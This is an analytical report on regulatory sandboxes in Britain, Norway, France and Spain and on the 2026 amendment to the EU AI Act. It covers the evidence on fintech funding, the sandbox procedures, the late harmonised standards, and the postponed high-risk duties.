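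At first the FCA admitted firms in cohorts, with two six-month test periods a year. Each firm got a case officer, who helped design the test and explained how the rules applied. Most start-ups also received a restricted authorisation covering only the volume of business in their test plan. The FCA could waive some of its rules or promise in a letter not to take enforcement action, but its *Regulatory Sandbox* page states that participants are not exempt from regulation. After the test, the firm reported its results and could apply to have the restrictions lifted.

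One firm promised to sell a customer's home within 90 days or lend the customer 95% of its value interest-free. If many homes had failed to sell, the firm might not have had the money for the loans, so the FCA made it hold extra capital. Demand was higher than expected, and the firm used its customers' reactions to settle on a better price.

The FCA accepted 166 of 501 applications, about a third, over seven cohorts (FCA, 2026). After the last cohort in 2021, it began taking applications all year round, as the Kalifa Review of British fintech had recommended (King, *FCA opens up regulatory sandbox*).

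After the first year, the FCA reported that 75% of the first cohort had completed their tests. Of those firms, about 90% were moving towards a wider launch and at least 40% had attracted investment. These figures are weak evidence of the sandbox's effect, because the FCA had chosen promising firms that might have done equally well without it.

### Two studies of fintech funding

*Inside the Regulatory Sandbox* (Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues, 2020) dealt with this problem by comparing participants with one another. Five cohorts entered the sandbox between November 2016 and April 2019, so at any time in that period some firms had entered and others that the FCA would later accept had not. The paper measured how each firm's fundraising changed after entry and compared this with the change over the same period among firms that had yet to enter. Its main sample contained 56 firms.

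After entering the sandbox, firms raised about 15% more capital than those still waiting to enter, or roughly $700,000 more on an average deal. The chance that a firm raised any money in a given quarter rose by 3.1 percentage points, about half the average of 6.1%.

The researchers then compared 54 participants with 158 firms that never entered but resembled them in age, industry, location, business status and the sex of the chief executive. The increase in capital was again about 15%. They also checked that firms about to enter were not already raising more money than later entrants.

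The 15% figure needs some care. Firms raised nothing in most quarters, and zero has no logarithm, so the main calculation adds one to every amount before taking logarithms. The result therefore mixes whether a firm raised money with how much it raised, and it depends partly on the unit of currency. Other statistical methods gave similar results, but the change in the chance of raising money is easier to interpret.

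Cornelli and colleagues considered three explanations: admission reassures investors about a firm's quality, the case officer's help lowers the cost of dealing with regulation, or the firm gets publicity. Young and small firms, which investors find hardest to judge, gained most. The number of new investors per deal rose, and more of them came from the United States. Firms whose chief executives had a background in law or finance gained less, which suggests that the others benefited from the case officer's advice. The effect was strongest in the first two quarters and faded after about two years, as expected if investors responded to the admission itself. The researchers reject publicity as the sole explanation but concede that it could also help small, young firms most.

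The published version of the study, *Regulatory Sandboxes and Fintech Funding* (Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues, 2024), also finds that participants were more likely to survive and took out more patents.

The comparison between cohorts cannot rule out that part of the increase would have come without the sandbox. This is because firms decide when to apply, the FCA requires them to be ready to test, and companies about to launch a product tend to need money.

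Hellmann, Montag and Vulkan (2022), in *The Impact of the Regulatory Sandbox on the FinTech Industry*, reached a different result for the same five cohorts. They matched each participant with a fast-growing start-up founded in the same industry and year. Participants had more employees and were 4.6 percentage points more likely to raise money in a given quarter, but they did no better after entry than before, which suggests that the FCA selected firms that were already stronger.

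| | Cornelli and colleagues | Hellmann and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Participants in the main funding sample | 56 | 38 |
| Average chance that a participant raised money in a quarter | 6.1% | 17.4% |
| Change in that chance after entry | Up 3.1 points | Down 1.4 points, statistically indistinguishable from zero |

Hellmann and colleagues attribute part of the disagreement to the way the two studies control for firms' characteristics. Their own estimate is also imprecise. The published figures imply a margin of error from a fall of about 8 points to a rise of about 6, so a gain of 3.1 points remains possible. These firms started from a much higher rate, so a gain of half would be more than 6 points and falls outside that range. In a master's thesis, *Shopping for Convenience?*, Ojeda Plasencia (2023) found no significant link between sandboxes and fintech funding across European countries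 from 2013 to 2021. This gives some further reason for doubt, although national totals could easily hide an effect on a few dozen small firms.

### Data protection advice in Norway and France

Norway's data protection authority, Datatilsynet, launched a sandbox for AI in autumn 2020, and its French counterpart, the CNIL, started one in 2021. Norway is not an EU member state, but it applies the EU's data protection law as part of the European Economic Area. Both authorities advise organisations on real projects and publish what they learned, without suspending the law. Datatilsynet presents this as an exchange in which a handful of organisations get free guidance and agree to full openness about the assessments.

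Both schemes are small. Datatilsynet chose four projects for its fifth round in December 2023, according to DataGuidance's *Norway*. If the earlier rounds were of similar size, it had chosen about 20 in total by then. The CNIL's first edition, on digital health, helped 12 projects, four of them intensively, according to a CNIL press kit. The CNIL's *Digital health and EdTech* (2023) counts eight projects across the first two editions, probably including only those given intensive help. The third edition, on AI in public services, again gave four projects intensive help, which would bring that total to 12.

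A Norwegian project on email shows how the process works. Staff in public bodies often lack the time to archive their emails, which makes it harder for citizens to check how officials reached a decision. Simplifai offers a machine-learning tool that does the archiving. But emails contain personal data about their writers, and a public body needs a legal basis to process those data. Simplifai and Datatilsynet examined whether the law allows such a tool, and worked with NVE, the country's water and energy directorate, on how public bodies can make informed choices when they buy one. The published report concluded that public bodies have a legal basis for using it. As Datatilsynet explains, such conclusions are neither binding decisions nor prior approval, and participants may ignore the advice. A town council that wants a similar tool can start from the published reasoning but must still examine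 its own case.

Other projects raise questions that a legal basis alone does not settle. The Norwegian welfare agency NAV wanted to predict how long people would stay on sick leave, and its final report discusses a tension between data protection and fairness. For example, an agency may have to collect data on who belongs to a minority before it can check whether its predictions disadvantage that group.

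The French employment agency France Travail brought the CNIL's sandbox a tool that helps its advisers suggest suitable training to job seekers. *Bac à sable « IA et services publics »* (2025) contains the CNIL's recommendations for this and other projects. The CNIL warns that the recommendations applied at the time of writing and rely on what the project teams told it. It wrote them itself, whereas Datatilsynet let one participant, an insurance industry body, write the final report on a planned channel for fraud tips. The regulator's own text is the safer guide for others, because a participant has an interest in how doubtful points are worded.

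No study appears to compare participants in either scheme with similar organisations outside it, and with so few projects such a study would prove little. Datatilsynet commissioned *Evaluering av Datatilsynet sandkasse for kunstig intelligens* (2023), an evaluation by the consultancy Agenda Kaupang. But this was less than three years after the launch, when evaluators could more easily ask whether participants valued the advice than find out how their systems affected the public.

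### Consumers, supervision and firms outside

Even if the British sandbox helps firms raise money, consumers may not be better off, since investors will also fund a profitable product that harms them. Cornelli and colleagues considered it too early to measure effects on consumers. The FCA's 2017 report gives some encouraging examples. In one test, customers saved significantly more than a comparable group without the product. In another, money transfers to South Africa cost less than the alternatives. The FCA also reported that every test had followed its standard safeguards, but it gave no figures on complaints or losses and did not track customers after the products launched more widely. In the data protection schemes, the people at risk are job seekers or patients, who take no part in the discussions between the regulator and the project team.

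The quality of supervision is also largely unknown. Nobody seems to have checked whether case officers give correct advice, or whether former participants later break fewer rules than similar firms. There is better evidence that regulators learn from sandboxes. When several participants could not open a bank account, the FCA saw first-hand that banks were turning away whole categories of firm. The Norwegian project on insurance fraud identified a need to change the rules. Learning this way takes effort, and a Norwegian official has said that the authority first had to change how it worked.

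Hellmann and colleagues looked for benefits to firms outside the sandbox. After a start-up entered the sandbox, more new companies appeared in its industry two to three quarters later, and more outside firms raised money after a year. One possible reason is that firms imitate those in the sandbox. Once the FCA has accepted one crowdfunding platform's way of checking that its investors understand the risks, rivals can expect it to accept the same method from them. But the researchers tested several time lags and found clear effects at only a few, and the FCA may have admitted firms from industries that were about to grow anyway. There appear to be no figures on how many other organisations have used the Norwegian and French reports.

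### Whether a sandbox favours the chosen firms

If investors treat admission as a sign of quality, as Cornelli and colleagues believe, the regulator gives the firms it admits an advantage over their competitors. Those competitors may also help to pay for it, because levies on regulated firms fund the FCA's sandbox. *The Sandbox Paradox*, published by the Mercatus Center, an American research centre that favours free markets, adds that customers may no longer be able to tell reliable products from those that merely have official support. It also warns that companies and regulators might start to exchange favours.

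The regulator acquires a stake in the firms' success. The FCA counted their investment and progress towards launch among its own "indicators of success", which gives it a reason to hesitate before stopping a participant's product. However, it also counted as a success a firm that closed its test in an orderly way for lack of customers. Datatilsynet faces a similar conflict because it must also enforce the law against organisations it has advised. DFØ, a Norwegian government agency, titled its 2024 evaluation of the whole authority *Både vaktbikkje og førerhund?* ("Both watchdog and guide dog?"). These conflicts could lead to regulatory capture, though they don't prove that it has happened.

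The FCA tries to discourage firms from using its sandbox as a seal of approval. Its *Apply to the Regulatory Sandbox* page tells applicants not to seek endorsement, and the page for its newer AI scheme, *Supercharged Sandbox*, states that taking part does not mean approval. Yet the FCA's *Innovation Insights* showcases participants such as Amplifi, which simplifies financial disclosures, and mentions the roughly £2.7 million it raised afterwards. Firms can also advertise their selection, as Simplifai does by citing both its place in the Norwegian sandbox and Datatilsynet's conclusion on a page promoting its product.

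Supporters answer that good design can limit participants' advantage over competitors. *Learning from Practice* (2025), from the CIPL, a think tank that has promoted data protection sandboxes since 2019, recommends clear criteria for entry and exit, fixed timelines and published reports. Published reports help competitors most, because they give everyone the legal reasoning that participants received. Norway and France publish much more of this reasoning than the FCA, which keeps firms' proposals confidential and releases mainly names and selected examples.

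Time limits restrict firms less than they appear to, because firms can enter a sandbox again. An FCA test normally lasts about six months, but seven firms in Cornelli and colleagues' data entered more than once. Amplifi took part in 2022 and 2023 and won a place again in 2026.

Published criteria still leave the regulator a lot of discretion. The FCA publishes its conditions, but officials must judge what counts as a "genuine innovation". The FCA can give several reasons for one refusal. According to its *Theme 4*, it gave failure to meet that condition as a reason for 58% of refusals in the year to March 2026, and a lack of need for support for 59%. Rejected firms cannot appeal. The Mercatus Center wants regulators to admit as many qualified firms as possible, but each firm needs a case officer's time, and the FCA accepted only 14 of the 142 applications it received that year.

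A regulator can reach more firms by answering individual questions than by running a sandbox. Britain's data protection authority promises to reply to new questions within 15 working days, CIPL reports. This would suit many companies that only need to know how a rule applies to them, though it is too little help for a company that needs to test a product on real customers.

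## Spain's AI sandbox and the sandbox rules of the AI Act

Britain, Norway and France set up their sandboxes by choice, but the AI Act requires every EU member state to have at least one AI sandbox, alone or jointly with other countries. Spain started early, with a pilot that ran from April 2025 to June 2026.

Articles 57 to 60 of the Act contain the basic sandbox rules, which the EU revised in the 2026 amendment. The Commission added the details in an implementing act of 10 November 2026. Europalov's *Kommisjonens gjennomføringsforordning (EU) 2026/2487* (2026), an entry in a Norwegian database of EU law, contains the act's recitals. The Commission's earlier draft, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) …/* (2025), describes the procedure step by step, though some details may have changed before adoption.

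### From application to exit report

A company can apply if its AI system is not yet on the market or is about to change substantially. Under the draft, the authority considers at least five points: whether the project faces a legal or practical difficulty that calls for a sandbox, how much regulators could learn from it, how far it serves the public interest, whether it is mature and economically viable, and how innovative it is. The authority must answer within three months. Rejected applicants can appeal, unlike those rejected by the British FCA. Small and medium-sized firms take part free of charge unless exceptional costs arise, and the final act lets authorities charge larger firms the actual cost of their participation.

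The company and the authority then agree on a plan. It sets out the legal requirements to be examined, the project's objectives and end date, and the safeguards against foreseeable risks. For software that detects distress in calls to a health line, the plan might be to spend six months measuring error rates for callers with different accents and testing ways for nurses to overrule the software. If the company wants to test on real calls, the plan must cover that too. Because voices are personal data, the data protection authority would help supervise the project.

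During the project, the authority gives guidance and monitors the work. If it finds a significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights that nobody can adequately reduce, it can suspend or end the test and must then inform the AI Office. Article 59 makes an exception that lets certain projects in the public interest process personal data, but Ahern expects its conditions to be burdensome.

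At the end, the company receives a written proof and an exit report. The written proof lists the activities the company completed and the legal requirements the authority examined. The exit report describes how the company and the authority resolved the main legal questions, and records any serious incidents and lessons for others. The draft gives the authority two months to deliver the report. The authority may publish the full report only if the company agrees, but it can publish non-confidential key findings.

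These documents matter mainly for the conformity assessment, the check a high-risk system must pass before it goes on sale. In some cases a notified body, an officially authorised independent organisation, carries out this check. Notified bodies and market surveillance authorities must take the exit report "positively into account" and speed up the assessment "to a reasonable extent". They can still disagree with the report, because a sandbox cannot grant a presumption of conformity.

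For many companies, a sandbox exit report would do little to speed up assessment. Among stand-alone high-risk uses, only biometric systems currently involve assessment by a notified body, according to the recitals of the 2026 amendment. The maker of a hiring tool assesses its own product, so an exit report would help mainly if an authority later asked questions about the tool.

### Protection from fines, but not from claims

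A sandbox participant that keeps to its agreed plan and follows the authority's guidance in good faith cannot receive an administrative fine under the AI Act. Article 57(12) extends this protection to other laws only if the authorities responsible for those laws took an active part in the supervision and gave guidance. An authority can still find that the participant has broken the law, and no plan can authorise a banned practice.

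The participant also remains liable for damage to others. If the distress software rated a caller in danger as calm and the caller came to harm, the family could sue the company even if it had followed every step of the plan. Ahern thinks this liability may deter applicants. She suggests compulsory insurance, which Britain chose for automated vehicles, and notes that the issue became more relevant when the Commission withdrew its proposed directive on AI liability in 2025.

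A company can also test a high-risk system on real people outside a sandbox. Article 60 originally allowed this for stand-alone uses such as hiring, and the European Union extended it in 2026 to AI in products such as medical devices. The company must write a testing plan, get the market surveillance authority's approval and normally get participants' informed consent. It can test alone or with a future customer at any time before launch. The test does not count as putting the system on the market, but the bans still apply. The company gets no continuing guidance, exit report or special protection from fines.

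A new Article 60a covers products regulated mainly by their own sectoral laws, such as machinery. Each member state decides whether to allow real-world tests for these products outside a sandbox, and must first notify the Commission of its rules for them. Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation extending real-world testing and AI regulatory sandbox* gives 2 August 2026 as the date from which the wider testing rules apply.

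### The Spanish pilot

Spain issued a royal decree on its sandbox in November 2023, a month before Parliament and the Council agreed on the AI Act. According to Legal AIR's *Spain legislates the EU's first AI Act Regulatory Sandbox*, the decree let companies assess high-risk systems, general-purpose systems and foundation models against the proposed Act. The first call for applications opened on 23 December 2024, after the Act had entered into force, and covered only high-risk systems. Spain's Ministry for Digital Transformation and Public Service (2024) wanted to help Spanish companies prepare for their duties under the Act and to turn the results into technical guides for others.

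More than 300 people attended an information session in January 2025, according to LUMSA's *Spain*, and the ministry received 44 applications. It selected 12 systems. The degree of innovation or technical complexity counted for 20% of the score, and the organisers also wanted a range of sectors, as Ahern reports:

| Area | Systems selected |
|---|---|
| Essential services | Credit scoring; transcription of emergency calls |
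| Biometrics | Age verification; facial recognition |
| Employment | Checking applications against job requirements; matching freelancers with projects |
| Critical infrastructure | Early warning of incidents in crowds; cybersecurity for electricity distribution |
| Machinery and health products | The remaining systems, including a telephone service that monitors patients |

Testing opened on 3 April 2025. Spain's data protection agency and its medicines and medical devices regulator also took part. The Ministry for Digital Transformation and Public Service's *Government successfully concludes Europe’s first artificial intelligence sandbox* (2026) describes the pilot's three phases. Participants first received training and advice on their legal duties, then analysed and adapted their systems, and finally were checked for compliance with the AI Act.

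According to AESIA, the Spanish agency that supervises AI, some of the participants' tests concerned governance and documentation, such as whether a company could trace its data and whether humans could oversee the system (AESIA, 2025). Others measured technical performance, including robustness, error rates and demographic bias. For a hiring tool, a bias test might compare how often the software rejects qualified women and equally qualified men.

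The pilot ended on 12 June 2026, when the ministry gave diplomas to the participants behind 11 of the 12 systems, without explaining what had happened to the other one.

The main public account of the results comes from the ministry, which organised the pilot and had an interest in its success. That account omits how many systems fell short at the start, what their developers changed and how much the work cost. One applicant, Nico de Luis of the recruitment start-up Shakers, told Sifted that taking part required staff time and that financial support would have let the company hire someone for the paperwork. A fair test of the pilot's benefits would compare the 12 selected systems with the 32 rejected ones, for example by how soon they reach the market and how many problems inspectors later find. It is too early for this comparison because the high-risk duties do not yet apply.

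### What regulators have learned so far

The pilot's most tangible product is a set of 16 guides that AESIA published in December 2025 and said came from experience in the sandbox. Two are introductory, 13 explain technical subjects and one is a manual for the accompanying checklists. They share some of the pilot's lessons with companies that didn't take part. They are not binding, and AESIA (2025) meant them as practical help until harmonised rules exist. The agency planned to update them once the 2026 amendment became law.

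The guides are weaker evidence of learning than they seem, because the ministry had promised them before anyone applied. But the ministry says it developed and improved them during the sandbox, which suggests that the projects affected the text. Better evidence would be a case where a test showed that AESIA's first interpretation of a requirement was unworkable, so the agency changed it. The ministry's closing statement mentions no such case.

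No sandbox is known to have changed a binding EU requirement for AI systems. The 2026 amendment was an obvious opportunity to apply lessons from the Spanish pilot, but its recitals don't mention the pilot. They justify the changes by late standards, slow preparations in member states and consultations with stakeholders. The timing partly explains this, since the Commission proposed the amendment a month before the guides appeared and lawmakers reached their deal a month before the pilot ended. Commission officials worked with Spain on the pilot and may have passed on lessons informally. But the published reasons fit Deckenbrunnen and colleagues' concern that later rule changes would rest on what companies tell officials instead of on test results.

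The pilot has had a clearer influence on Spain's plans for further sandboxes. On 26 May 2026, the Spanish government approved an AI bill that would allow other authorities to set up sandboxes in their own sectors. According to the Ministry for Digital Transformation and Public Service, the bill builds on the pilot and would require the authorities responsible for the relevant policy areas and for fundamental rights to take part in every sandbox. Management Solutions' *Draft Organic Law on the Responsible Use and Governance of AI* adds that AESIA would run the mandatory sandbox and that the responsible authorities would publish annual reports.

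The implementing act should make it easier for regulators to learn from one another. Authorities will use common templates, which should make exit reports from different countries easier to compare. But if Spain and Poland, for example, measure a hiring tool's errors differently, their figures will not be comparable even though their reports use the same template. The AI Board and the Commission are to evaluate the sandboxes' impact, and may ask an independent body to do it.

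### Readiness in the other member states

In June 2025, Ahern searched public sources for every member state's plans and found a working AI Act sandbox only in Spain. According to the totals from that search in *AI regulatory sandboxes* (Marcelin, 2026), five more countries were setting one up, four had said they intended to and 16 had not announced any plans. These figures add up to 26 countries, although the EU has 27 member states. They are also well over a year old, so other sandboxes may have opened since. In Spain, the bill now provides the basis for new calls.

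Countries are also organising their sandboxes differently. Spain puts its mandatory sandbox in a specialised AI agency, while the Czech Republic has given the task to its standards agency. Luxembourg plans to offer participants an "assurance of compliance" and leave official certification to notified bodies.

Member states originally had to have a sandbox running by 2 August 2026. The amendment, which took effect six days before that deadline, moved it to 2 August 2027. The original date was hard to defend because the Commission was late with its implementing act on sandbox procedures, adopting it more than three months after that date. Under the European Commission's *Article 58*, the act is meant to prevent fragmentation across the EU. A country that met the original deadline would have had to choose its procedures before the act was adopted and perhaps change them afterwards.

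The common rules became firmer in at least one respect between draft and adoption. In the draft, authorities were to take the AI Board's templates into account. Under the recitals of the final act, they should apply the templates and depart from them only where a project strictly requires it.

The amendment also allows the AI Office to open a sandbox at EU level, with priority for small and medium-sized companies. When the Commission proposed this sandbox, the law firm CMS expected it to start in 2028, but the final article sets no date and leaves the decision to the Office. The sandbox would cover only systems that the Office supervises, such as a chatbot whose provider also made the underlying model. Few small companies make such systems, so the priority may help few of them. A start-up that builds a hiring tool on another company's model would normally apply to a national sandbox.

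In September 2026, the Commission separately proposed a recommendation on common principles for sandboxes in all sectors. The Brussels Times' *Regulatory sandboxes gain EU-wide support, aiming to ease risks for innovators* (2026) reported on 4 December that member states had agreed on it. Divissenko (2026), in *National Regulatory Sandboxes*, sees the proposal as a quiet attempt to simplify regulation from the bottom up. The recommendation is not binding, but it allows for sandboxes that temporarily exempt companies from specific legal requirements. AI Act sandboxes offer no general exemption of this kind.

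### Capacity, coordination and demand

Ahern warns that authorities may lack the capacity to run AI Act sandboxes, that countries may interpret the law differently, and that companies may not want to take part.

Sandboxes strain supervisors' capacity partly because the products vary so much. Spain's supervisors had to handle credit scoring, facial recognition and patient monitoring in a single group. Each project needs people who understand the technology, the AI Act and other laws, such as those on equality and data protection. Even if all 27 EU countries ran a pilot of Spain's size, they would handle only 324 systems in about 14 months. Small countries can share a sandbox, but they still need experts who speak the participants' languages and know their national laws.

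If national authorities coordinate poorly, they could give companies conflicting advice. Suppose one authority accepts a credit scoring system because a bank employee can overrule it, while another requires the employee to review every refusal. A company that wants the easier answer has a reason to apply in the first country. Ahern calls this sandbox arbitrage and expects providers to exploit such differences. Governments may encourage it, because a popular sandbox can help a country attract AI businesses. An authority that wants to show high demand will find it harder to be strict, which can lead to regulatory capture.

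There is no evidence yet that companies choose sandboxes for their leniency, but too few sandboxes are operating for much evidence to exist. The common selection criteria and templates reduce the opportunity to do so. Mutual recognition, another aim of the implementing act, could increase the incentive, because a favourable report from a lenient authority is more useful if every country must recognise it. Independent notified bodies offer some protection, but providers assess many stand-alone systems themselves. Companies also have a reason to prefer a strict sandbox, because a report from a respected authority is more likely to convince customers and inspectors elsewhere.

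The third problem is that companies have other ways to prepare for the Act, and a sandbox offers them only part of what they want:

| | Sandbox | Real-world test outside a sandbox | Harmonised standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help from an authority | Guidance throughout the project | Approval of the testing plan | None required |
| Special protection from AI Act fines | Yes, if the company follows the plan and guidance in good faith | No | No, but authorities presume that the company complies |
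| Value in a conformity assessment | Assessors must take the exit report into account | The company can use its own test results | Presumption of conformity with the requirements the standard covers |

A company in a sandbox may have to show its algorithms and trade secrets to officials who may also deal with its competitors. The officials may also find faults that the company would rather correct in private. Ahern cites anecdotal evidence from advisers that many large companies may skip the sandbox because it would duplicate legal advice and testing they can already pay for. Smaller firms have more to gain from the sandbox's free guidance.

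Spain's sandbox received 44 applications for 12 places, including 18 from small and medium-sized companies and six from start-ups. Demand can therefore exceed supply, but this was the first AI Act sandbox in the EU, and its novelty and publicity may have attracted companies that would not apply to later ones.

Confidentiality helps sandboxes attract companies but limits what others can learn from them. Spain promised participants permanent confidentiality for their business secrets and the data they supplied. The Bundesnetzagentur promises on its *AI regulatory sandboxes* page to share lessons from sandboxes with all AI innovators. If participants refuse to publish their exit reports, competitors will get only the findings the authority can release and may have to work out the same legal questions again. Norway's data protection sandbox largely avoided this problem by making openness about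 its assessments a condition of entry, but this could deter companies with valuable trade secrets.

### Why delayed duties reduce the reason to enter

The amendment postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Until those duties apply, authorities cannot fine developers for breaching them, so a sandbox's protection from fines is of little use to most developers of high-risk systems.

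The transitional rules give companies another reason to stay out of sandboxes. A company that puts a high-risk system on the market before the duties start can generally keep selling it without meeting those duties until it significantly changes the system's design. Sandbox projects normally take place before launch, so a company with a nearly finished hiring tool might choose to launch in autumn 2027 rather than spend that time in a sandbox and miss the cut-off.

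Companies will still need guidance, however. By October 2026, the European standards bodies had published only one harmonised standard for the high-risk rules, on quality management, according to a timeline by the European Parliament's research service based partly on European Commission data. Until the others are published, a sandbox is one of the few places where a company can get an authority's view on its own product. The new dates give companies slightly more time to use one, because sandboxes must now open four months before the duties for stand-alone systems begin. Under the original timetable, both had the same deadline. Four months is still too short for a project as long as Spain's. If a country opened its sandbox on the last permitted day and its first projects took 14 months, they would finish in October 2028, after all the high-risk duties had begun.

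Companies in the Spanish pilot had prepared for duties due to start in August 2026. About a month before they finished, lawmakers agreed to give their competitors until December 2027 or later. The amendment also moved machinery to its own sectoral law. The Commission must now write equivalent AI requirements into that law, so much of the work on machinery projects should remain useful, but the participants cannot yet know the exact wording.

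## The delayed high-risk rules and the 2026 amendment

The 2026 amendment postponed the most detailed part of the AI Act, the duties for high-risk systems, mainly because the technical standards for them were late. It also loosened some other duties, tightened a few and removed one way for a code of practice to become binding.

### Private standards behind the high-risk duties

Most of the high-risk duties are open norms in Kaplow's sense. Under Article 9, for example, the risk that remains after a provider's precautions must be "acceptable". A company that sells hiring software cannot tell from this how often its product may wrongly reject a qualified applicant. Harmonised standards should translate such words into procedures and tests that engineers can follow. As the European Commission explained to the European Ombudsman in February 2026, the process has four steps:

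1. The Commission asks one or more European standards bodies to write the standards. For AI it did so in May 2023, before Parliament and the Council had adopted the Act, and it replaced the request in 2025.
2. Experts draft the text. The bodies in charge, CEN and CENELEC, are private organisations whose members are national standards bodies such as Germany's DIN. They set up their joint committee on AI, JTC 21, in June 2021.
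3. Anyone may comment on a finished draft, and the national members then vote.
4. The Commission checks the standard against the law and, if satisfied, publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal.

The presumption of conformity begins only with the fourth step. Following a standard is optional, but most companies will probably choose it as the easiest way to comply, which gives whoever writes the standards great influence.

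According to Corporate Europe Observatory's *Bias baked in* (2025), the AI Act is the first law to use harmonised standards to show respect for fundamental rights as well as product safety. Engineers can agree on how to test whether a toy catches fire, but it is partly a political question how much bias a hiring tool may have. Standards also tend to prescribe a process instead of a result. Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, who took part in the drafting for a long time, warned that a company could complete every required step against bias and still sell a harmful product.

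The committee fell behind early. In 2024 the JRC, the Commission's research centre, reported that committee members had often struggled to agree on what the standards should cover. The Commission wanted the standards in 2025, but in February of that year about a dozen of its officials reviewed all the drafts and found problems, including technical requirements with the wrong level of detail. In October CEN and CENELEC adopted an "exceptional package" to speed up the work (*Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*, 2025). They cut the number of stages before publication and gave the most delayed drafts to a small group. CMS reported that several committee members had warned that this could undermine consensus.

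CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced the first standard, which came out in July 2026. It covers quality management, or how a provider organises its work, and does not specify how accurate its product must be. Digital Policy Alert dates the standard's reference in the Official Journal to 14 October. So no standard gave any company the presumption of conformity on 2 August 2026, when the first high-risk duties were due to begin.

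### Who sits on the committee

CEN and CENELEC do not publish a list of JTC 21's members, and their code of conduct restricts what participants may reveal about one another. Corporate Europe Observatory therefore reconstructed the membership from the internet. It searched LinkedIn for mentions of the committee, then added people whom others had named in posts and a few who appeared in material such as conference profiles. It found 143 people:

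| Affiliation | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | 54 | 38% |
| Consultancies | 24 | 17% |
| Universities and think tanks | 23 | 16% |
| Civil society | 13 | 9% |
| Others (the remainder) | 29 | 20% |

More than half of the company representatives worked for European firms and nearly a quarter for American ones. Most European companies had one representative, while Microsoft and IBM had four each.

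The count is incomplete. The Commission put the total at more than 200 experts, and the campaigners could not confirm every claim of membership. They saw no reason to expect a bias in who mentions the committee online, but consultants may mention it more often than civil servants do, because advertising their seat can attract clients.

The Ombudsman's inquiry asked CEN and CENELEC about transparency, and they did not address these figures in their reply. They pointed to the public enquiry on each draft, and to a website, a LinkedIn group and a newsletter that go beyond their usual practice. The European Commission forwarded the reply and cited a survey that a task group of the committee had launched in March 2025. Civil society groups, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts in that survey. Yet in January 2025 the Commission had told Corporate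 Europe Observatory that industry was still the majority. Outsiders cannot check the survey because the results are on a password-protected platform, and the Commission gave neither the number of replies nor a definition of "independents".

Neither headcount measures influence well, because national bodies cast the final votes and a company with offices in several countries can join the national body in each. One expert told the campaigners that people from seven countries had voiced very similar opinions and turned out to have the same manager. Microsoft employees regularly headed at least three national delegations, although a head of delegation must present the position that the national body has agreed. The EU funds four associations to represent small firms, consumers, workers and the environment. They have no vote, although the association for small firms chairs the working group responsible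 for the standards on risk and quality management.

A dispute over quality management shows both the influence of large companies and its limits. According to an expert on the committee, big American technology companies pushed for an existing international standard, ISO/IEC 42001, which a Microsoft employee had edited. That standard treats risk as risk to the organisation, while the AI Act covers risks to people's health, safety and rights. Under it, a provider could have weighed harm to job applicants against its own profits. The Commission ruled the international standard unsuitable, and the committee wrote EN 18286 instead. Corporate Europe Observatory reports that the dispute delayed the start of this work by more than a year.

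The campaigners complained to the Ombudsman in July 2025. They wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations and the committee's minutes, and to make consultants disclose their clients. The Commission replied that conflict-of-interest rules like those for its own expert groups would exclude AI companies, whose technical knowledge the committee needs. That is a good reason to let companies take part, but it hardly justifies withholding their names. On 25 November 2026, the Ombudsman found no maladministration, because the Commission holds the standards bodies accountable and reviews the substance of each standard before approving it (European Ombudsman, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability*, 2026). But she encouraged the Commission to press the standards bodies for more transparent procedures.

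### From proposal to law in eight months

The Commission proposed the amendment on 19 November 2025. The European Parliament and the Council settled their positions in March 2026 and reached a deal on 7 May. Parliament approved the text on 16 June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, and the Council did so on 29 June. The amendment appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July and came into force on 27 July, six days before the first high-risk duties would have begun.

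More than a quarter of the members who took part in the June vote abstained, but the totals do not show what they objected to. Rejecting the whole text would also have meant losing the new ban on nudification systems and letting the high-risk duties start without standards.

| High-risk systems | Original start | New start | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone uses, such as hiring or marking exams | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 | 16 months |
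| AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 | 12 months |

The European Union's lawmakers explain in recitals 2 and 40 that the standards, the national authorities and the arrangements for assessing products were late. They conclude in recital 2 that compliance had become a heavier burden than expected, and warn in recital 40 that keeping the original date could have raised costs significantly. Recital 2 also says that the changes should not lower the level of protection. The content of the duties can still meet that aim, but a person who applies for a job in early 2027 will not yet benefit from them.

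The exemption for systems already on the market will make the delay much longer for some products. Under Recital 39, a single unit is enough to qualify, so a company that sells one copy of a hiring tool before 2 December 2027 can keep selling the same version to new customers afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

The new dates are fixed, so the duties will start whether or not the remaining standards are ready. Kilian, Jäck and Ebel (2025), in *Making digital regulation work*, estimate that companies need at least 12 months to apply the standards. Kilian sits on the board of the German AI Association and runs a company that tests AI systems, so he has a professional interest in the question. If the estimate is right, any standard published after 2 December 2026 will give makers of stand-alone systems less time than they need before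 the duties start.

### Duties that became looser

For two smaller duties, the final text lies between the original Act and the Commission's proposal. The wording of the proposal survives in the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), a compromise draft of 12 February that marks each change:

| Duty | AI Act, 2024 | Commission's proposal | Amendment, 2026 |
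|---|---|---|---|
| AI literacy | Companies ensure that staff who work with AI know enough about it | Member states and the Commission encourage companies to do so | Companies take measures to support learning but need not guarantee any level of knowledge |
| Registration of systems that are exempt from the high-risk rules | Provider makes an entry in an EU database | No entry | Provider makes a shorter entry |

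The registration duty covers systems that are used in a high-risk field but pose no significant risk, such as a tool that only converts job applications to a common format. The provider decides for itself whether its system poses a significant risk, so without the database an authority might not know that the system exists. Governments had restored the registration duty in their draft by February. That draft still freed companies from the literacy duty, which returned later in the negotiations.

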